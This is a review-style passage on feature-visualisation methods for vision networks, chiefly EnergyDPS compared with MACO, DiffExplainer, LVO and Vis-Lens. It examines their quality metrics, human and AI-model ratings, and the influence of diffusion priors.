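Zhou and colleagues want images from a distribution q that favours strong activation but stays as close as possible to natural images:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(βs(x))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and β sets how much activation counts. Suppose only three images exist:

| Image | p(x) | s(x) | q(x) if exp(β) = 10 | q(x) if exp(β) = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
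| B | 0.09 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.01 | 2 | 0.36 | 0.91 |

For exp(β) = 10, the products are 0.90 × 1, 0.09 × 10 and 0.01 × 100. Dividing each by their sum, 2.80, gives the values in the fourth column. Activation maximisation and a search for the peak of q would both return only C, so even a regularised search with a perfect prior would not show that A and B together make up 64% of the distribution.

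Of all distributions with a given average activation, the tilted one has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from p. The usual alternative is to apply a threshold, for example by collecting every photograph that activates a unit above some level. Keeping only images with an activation of at least 1 gives a set that is 90% B and 10% C, with an average activation of 1.1 and a divergence from p of 3.3 bits. Tilting with exp(β) = 11 gives 29% A, 32% B and 39% C, which has the same average activation but a divergence of only 2.2 bits.

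Zhou and colleagues also object that a threshold fills the set with images that barely pass it, as B does here. Raising the threshold slightly would remove B and leave only C, which could completely change what the unit appears to detect. The tilted distribution changes smoothly with β, but its requirement applies only to the average activation. Image A would therefore make up 29% of what a viewer sees, even though it does not activate the unit at all. In their experiments, the researchers avoid this problem by guiding the images to roughly the activation that the best photographs produce.

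### The case against a single optimised image

Zhou and colleagues' main theoretical criticism of activation maximisation is that the peak of a distribution is not a typical sample from it, as with Theis's coin tosses. They illustrate this with a list of d random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The most probable list is all zeros, but a typical list, treated as a vector, has a length of about √d. With 100 numbers the typical length is 10, and the chance of a length below 5 is less than one in a million. A colour picture 256 pixels square has 196,608 numbers. An imperfect optimiser does not solve the problem, because it still ends up close to the peak unless its errors are about as large as √d.

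One DINOv3 feature shows what a single image can miss. Samples with low activation contained green, court-like surfaces and line markings, but often no clear ball. As activation rose, a tennis ball became prominent and the surroundings varied more. A search for the maximum activation would probably have shown only the ball.

Whether that is a fault depends on what the image is for. Olah and colleagues wanted synthesis to separate causes from their usual surroundings, so an isolated ball is a good result for their purpose. Someone who wants to predict the feature's response to ordinary photographs also needs to know about the courts. The human experiments with photographs from below the top of the activation range suggest that images of peak activation are poor guides for such predictions.

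### Steering the denoising

EnergyDPS adds one operation to each denoising step. After the ordinary update, the program changes the noisy picture by

ζβ · ∂s(x̂₀)/∂xᵢ

where x̂₀ is the current estimate of the clean picture and ζ is a step size. The program runs x̂₀ through the network under study to obtain the activation, then backpropagates through that network and the diffusion model to find how each number in the noisy picture affects it. Neither network needs further training. Because the activation comes from x̂₀, the network under study receives something closer to a photograph than the noisy picture would be.

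This only approximates the tilted distribution. The exact correction depends on the average of exp(βs) over all the clean pictures that a noisy one might become. Suppose exp(β) is 10, and a noisy picture is equally likely to become a picture with an activation of 0 or one with an activation of 2. The average is then (1 + 100)/2, or 50.5. The estimate x̂₀ blends the two pictures, and if the blend has an activation of 1, EnergyDPS in effect uses 10 instead of 50.5.

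The paper's proof applies to an ideal sampler that uses the exact correction. An additional network could learn this correction, but Zhou and colleagues rejected that option because the network would need retraining for every feature and every value of β. They also depart from the formula by switching the steering off at any step where the activation exceeds a preset cap.

### Tests on DINOv3

DINOv3 is a vision network trained without labels. Zhou and colleagues trained a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, on one of its middle layers and visualised 100 randomly chosen features. They defined a feature's activation as 0.3 times its highest value in the image plus 0.7 times the average of its positive values. Using the maximum alone had produced more repetitive textures.

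They compared EnergyDPS with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which adjusts a text prompt until the images Stable Diffusion generates from it activate the feature. The adjustable part of the prompt is lists of numbers instead of words. The researchers argue that any prompt is a bottleneck, because many features respond to patterns that text cannot describe. DEXTER, a related method restricted to real words, reached an activation of only 1.4 on one feature, while the others reached about 15.

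For a fair comparison, they tuned each method to roughly the activation of the four ImageNet photographs that excite the feature most. They then rated the images with QualiCLIP and NRQM, two scores that judge an image without a reference picture. Higher is better for both:

| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.423 | 4.49 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.326 | 6.75 |
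| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.579 | 6.78 |
| EnergyDPS with a faces-only prior | not reported | 0.479 | 6.74 |

EnergyDPS did best on both scores, although its lead over DiffExplainer on NRQM was negligible. MACO did better than DiffExplainer on QualiCLIP but much worse on NRQM. The same reversal appeared when the researchers repeated the test on an earlier and a later layer, so it is unlikely to be due to the particular 100 features tested.

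The last row of the table comes from a test of how much the prior matters. Zhou and colleagues replaced the ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 pictures of faces, and concluded that the quality of the explanations drops noticeably. QualiCLIP fell, but NRQM hardly changed. Both scores were still better than MACO's, even though a face model is an odd choice for visualising features that respond to mesh or candles. Neither score depends on which feature an image is supposed to show, so a good-looking picture can score well even if it shows the wrong thing.

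In its comparison with MACO, the paper also gives the wrong expansion of the method's name and describes it as adjusting pixels directly, whereas the published version adjusts only the phases. Either the description is mistaken or the researchers tested a different method.

### Where QualiCLIP and NRQM come from

QualiCLIP develops an earlier score called CLIP-IQA. As *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2025) explains, CLIP-IQA measures how similar CLIP's representation of an image is to its representations of two phrases, such as "a good photo" and "a bad photo". If these similarities are c⁺ and c⁻, the score has the form

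Q = exp(kc⁺) / (exp(kc⁺) + exp(kc⁻))

where k is a scaling factor. With k at 100 and similarities of 0.26 and 0.24, Q is about 0.88. Nobody has to rate any images to set this up.

But CLIP responds mostly to what a picture shows. Agnolucci, Galteri and Bertini (2024), in *Quality-Aware Image-Text Alignment for Opinion-Unaware Image Quality Assessment*, damaged 1,000 photographs by increasing amounts and found that CLIP-IQA's scores followed the amount of damage only weakly. They therefore retrained CLIP's image encoder on 140,000 clean photographs, using 24 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and compression, at five strengths each. Training moved the less damaged version of a photograph closer to "Good photo" and further from "Bad photo". This again required no human ratings, which are expensive to collect, as one dataset of 40,000 images needed about four million. They used existing human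 ratings only to test the finished score, which agreed with those ratings better than earlier scores of its kind did.

Those tests used photographs, some with artificial damage and some with faults from cameras and compression. During training, QualiCLIP ranked only versions of the same photograph. Agnolucci and colleagues note that one cannot assume anything about the relative quality of two unlabelled images with completely different content. Comparing MACO with DiffExplainer, however, means comparing images with different content.

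NRQM is based on many more human judgements, but of a narrower kind. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2017) developed it in *Learning a no-reference quality metric for single-image super-resolution* to evaluate programs that enlarge small pictures. They shrank 30 photographs by six factors and enlarged them again with nine programs, which gave 1,620 images. Fifty people rated every image from 0 to 10, for a total of 81,000 ratings. The researchers then fitted a model that predicts the ratings from the strengths of different frequencies, in small areas and across the whole image, and from abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, without any information about objects.

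On one photograph, NRQM ranked people's three favourite enlargements in the same order as people did, but it ranked their fourth favourite seventh out of nine. People also tended to give higher ratings to enlargements of smoother scenes.

Ma and colleagues developed NRQM because existing scores, which others had fitted to noise and compression, worked less well on enlarged pictures. That is a good reason to doubt that NRQM works on feature visualisations, which differ from photographs in other ways. An enlarged photograph has lost detail but keeps the layout of a real scene, whereas a visualisation may contain crisp, well-formed textures arranged in a way that would not occur in a photograph.

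Neither EnergyDPS nor its competitors optimise QualiCLIP or NRQM, so the evaluation avoids the circularity of using LPIPS both to guide a search and to score its results. That could change if feature visualisation methods start to optimise such scores, as has happened in image enlargement. *Augmenting Perceptual Super Resolution via Image Quality Predictors* (2025) first compares no-reference scores with human judgements of enlarged pictures, then trains a network to raise such a score directly. The same approach would be riskier for feature visualisation, where nobody has yet established how well the scores agree with human judgements.

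### Ratings by four people and two AI models

Zhou and colleagues also asked four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, to rate the images. For each of the 100 features and each method, the rater saw a grid of four images without the name of the method or the feature. The rater described what the images had in common and scored how clearly they showed it, from 1 (no visible shared concept) to 4 (a very clear one). The AI models received the same grids and the same scale. These are the average scores:

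| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Person 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Person 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Person 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| Average of the four people | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

All six raters gave EnergyDPS the highest average rating, which is more convincing than its lead on the automatic scores. However, Person 1's average rating for EnergyDPS was only 0.13 higher than for MACO.

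The human ratings cannot settle the disagreement between QualiCLIP and NRQM. The paper's summary gives human averages of 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, which would make them practically equal, but those figures match the averages of only the first three people. With the fourth included, MACO leads by 0.23. Even that lead means little, because the four people differ so much that one person's reading of the scale can decide the order. Persons 1 and 4 each rated MACO a full point higher than DiffExplainer, while Person 3 rated it more than a point lower. Person 3's average of 1.02 for MACO means that at least 98 of its 100 grids received the lowest possible score.

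The AI models' averages mostly fall within the range of the human averages, and GPT-5.4's are close to the human average for MACO and EnergyDPS. This is encouraging but falls far short of showing that a model could replace human raters. To do that, a model would have to agree with people about individual features, and averages over 100 features hide any disagreement at that level. Averages over whole networks similarly made LPIPS look nearly as good as DreamSim.

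In a separate pilot, the researchers used EnergyDPS to visualise 100 single neurons and 100 transcoder features, with GPT-5.4 as the only judge. It gave a score of 3 or 4 to 28% of the neurons and 74% of the features. The gap is large enough to be credible, and it fits the view that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. But since no people took part, some of the gap could reflect what is easy for GPT-5.4 to summarise.

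The researchers also embedded the descriptions in CLIP's text space and measured their variance. EnergyDPS had the lowest variance (0.251), followed by DiffExplainer (0.264) and MACO (0.292). Descriptions with higher scores counted for more, so this measure is not independent of the ratings.

The study did not collect ratings of natural photographs, although the researchers had already found the four that activate each feature most and printed some of them beside the synthetic images. Without those ratings, the study cannot show whether EnergyDPS explains a feature better than its best photographs do. In prediction tests, photographs have repeatedly worked at least as well as synthetic images. Photographs are slower to obtain if each feature needs its own scan of ImageNet, which the paper reports took 4,252 seconds per sample, compared with 96 for EnergyDPS and 48 for MACO. But a program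 can record the activations of many features in one scan, and a scan that covered all 100 would take about 43 seconds per feature.

Raters were also never asked to predict how a feature would respond to a new image. Four clear pictures of candles would be rated 4 whether the feature detects candles, flames or dark backgrounds.

### How much of the picture comes from the prior?

A diffusion model has the same attribution problem as any learned prior. Two of the paper's experiments show how much a picture can change while the feature's activation stays the same.

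In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues steered the pictures towards both a feature and a text prompt describing a great white shark. They strengthened the prompt's influence until the pictures' match with it rose from about 4 to 41. The pictures changed greatly, but the feature's activation stayed between 16 and 18. In the other experiment, they replaced the prompt with a reference image and pulled the pixels towards it. The pictures came to resemble the reference, while the activation again stayed about the same.

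The researchers take this as a warning against adding outside objectives, since these can change what a visualisation shows. If a picture can be pulled towards an arbitrary reference and still activate the feature as strongly as its best photographs do, the activation may also come from a small part of the picture or from faint patterns that people would not notice. In the second case, the pictures would be adversarial examples, and the diffusion model evidently did not prevent the activation from persisting. Covering parts of the pictures, or switching off the channels through which photographs normally activate the feature, would help distinguish these explanations.

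Zhou and colleagues take interpretability to mean expressing the network's behaviour in a form that people can understand, which is not the same as visual realism. They still use natural images because people can inspect them directly and because DINOv3 learned from them. Where people cannot read the raw data, the prior should describe something they can read. In seismic imaging, for example, it would describe the reconstructed map of the ground rather than the recorded waves.

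They also admit that this prior can hide unnatural evidence. For example, a diffusion model trained on ordinary photographs would tend to suppress the wrong colours that revealed the swapped channels in Nguyen and colleagues' network. Raising β would allow more unnatural images, but a viewer could not tell that β was too low.

Stronger steering moves the images further from the prior. For a feature that seems to detect heart shapes, Zhou and colleagues compared 2,000 steered samples with 2,000 unsteered ones using Kernel Inception Distance, a relative of FID. The distance was 29.7 at an average activation of 6.17 and 64.66 at 16.17, compared with 0.32 between two unsteered sets. A large distance is unavoidable, because even real photographs of heart-shaped things would be far from a random selection of ImageNet images.

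### Visualising features inside a diffusion model

A diffusion model can also be the network under study. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) visualised parts of a Stable Diffusion model fine-tuned on pictures in various artistic styles. Their method, latent visualisation by optimisation (LVO), also published in May, adapts ordinary activation maximisation to diffusion models. It therefore returns one optimised image per search, whereas EnergyDPS draws samples.

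Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of a picture, called a latent, and LVO searches over latents. Most values in a latent lie between −3 and 3, and values outside this range cause oversaturation when Stable Diffusion converts the latent back into a picture. LVO therefore penalises such values along with the usual high-frequency patterns. A feature may also behave differently at different stages of denoising, so the researchers find up to three stages at which it is most often among the strongest features, and make a separate image for each.

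The diffusion model acts as a prior only by providing the picture from which the search starts. The program generates this picture while artificially amplifying the feature. Without this starting picture, the search ended in noise for every channel and feature tested in this comparison.

One feature produced coloured strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. The training pictures that activated it had no common object or texture, but they shared a diagonal composition that was hard to notice without the visualisation. The search started from amplified pictures that had no consistent diagonal, so the strokes must have come from the search itself. The activation reached 10.6, compared with a maximum of 3 to 4 in normal use, so, as with other visualisations of peak activation, the strokes may not show what the feature normally responds to. A good test of whether it responds to diagonals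 would be to show people new pictures and ask them to predict which ones activate it.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski did not run such a test or have outside viewers judge the images. They compared the visualisations by eye with training pictures and with the effects of amplifying each feature because, they argued, there is still no accepted metric for human interpretability. They tuned the settings on the first 30 channels and the first 30 sparse-autoencoder features, and changed a setting only when the images looked better. One option helped some features and harmed others, so they tried both versions and reported the better one. Crook's objection to choosing methods by their intelligibility therefore applies to this work almost as directly as it did to the methods of 2017.

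Stronger random transformations turned one feature's muddy, crowd-like texture into clear cables. Cables also appear in the training pictures that activate the feature, which gives the clearer image some independent support. But a researcher who keeps adjusting the settings until the image matches these pictures can no longer use the match as a test of the image.

A score of photographic realism would not help here. The model's ordinary outputs include pointillist cats and butterflies, so a faithful visualisation might look like a painting.

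### Vis-Lens and realism measured by FID

Zhao and colleagues' method, Vis-Lens, moves a photograph's code towards a high-activation centre. They claim better "perceptual realism" than BrainACTIV based on a lower FID for every brain region they report, but they did not have people judge the images.

The FID calculation makes the claim hard to interpret. Each method started from the same 1,000 photographs and produced two versions of each, one meant to raise a region's activity and one meant to lower it. The researchers pooled each method's 2,000 images and compared them with the original photographs, each counted twice. A method that returned every photograph unchanged would get 0, the best possible score. The score therefore depends on how close the images stay to the originals as well as how natural they look, and a convincing picture of a face would worsen it if the original showed a street.

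Vis-Lens did not do better simply by changing the images less. When the aim was to lower activity, it produced the larger decrease in all seven regions in the main comparison, whereas BrainACTIV raised the predicted activity in four of them. BrainACTIV uses one direction to raise activity and reverses it to lower activity, while Vis-Lens learns a separate centre for each purpose. But the FID was calculated on both kinds of image together, so it does not measure how natural the activity-raising images are on their own, which are the ones that correspond to feature visualisations.

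The model that predicts brain activity uses DINO features, so it at least does not rely on the CLIP features that both methods edit. A predictor fitted to another person's brain gave broadly similar results for Vis-Lens.

For artificial networks, the evidence that Vis-Lens finds what a unit responds to comes from individual examples. The photographs that most activated one unit showed green plants and insects, and Vis-Lens produced images that matched this theme and activated the unit more than BrainACTIV's did. Vis-Lens's images also produced higher activation in a vision transformer unit, but Zhao and colleagues found the underlying concept ambiguous. They leave experiments with human participants to future work.
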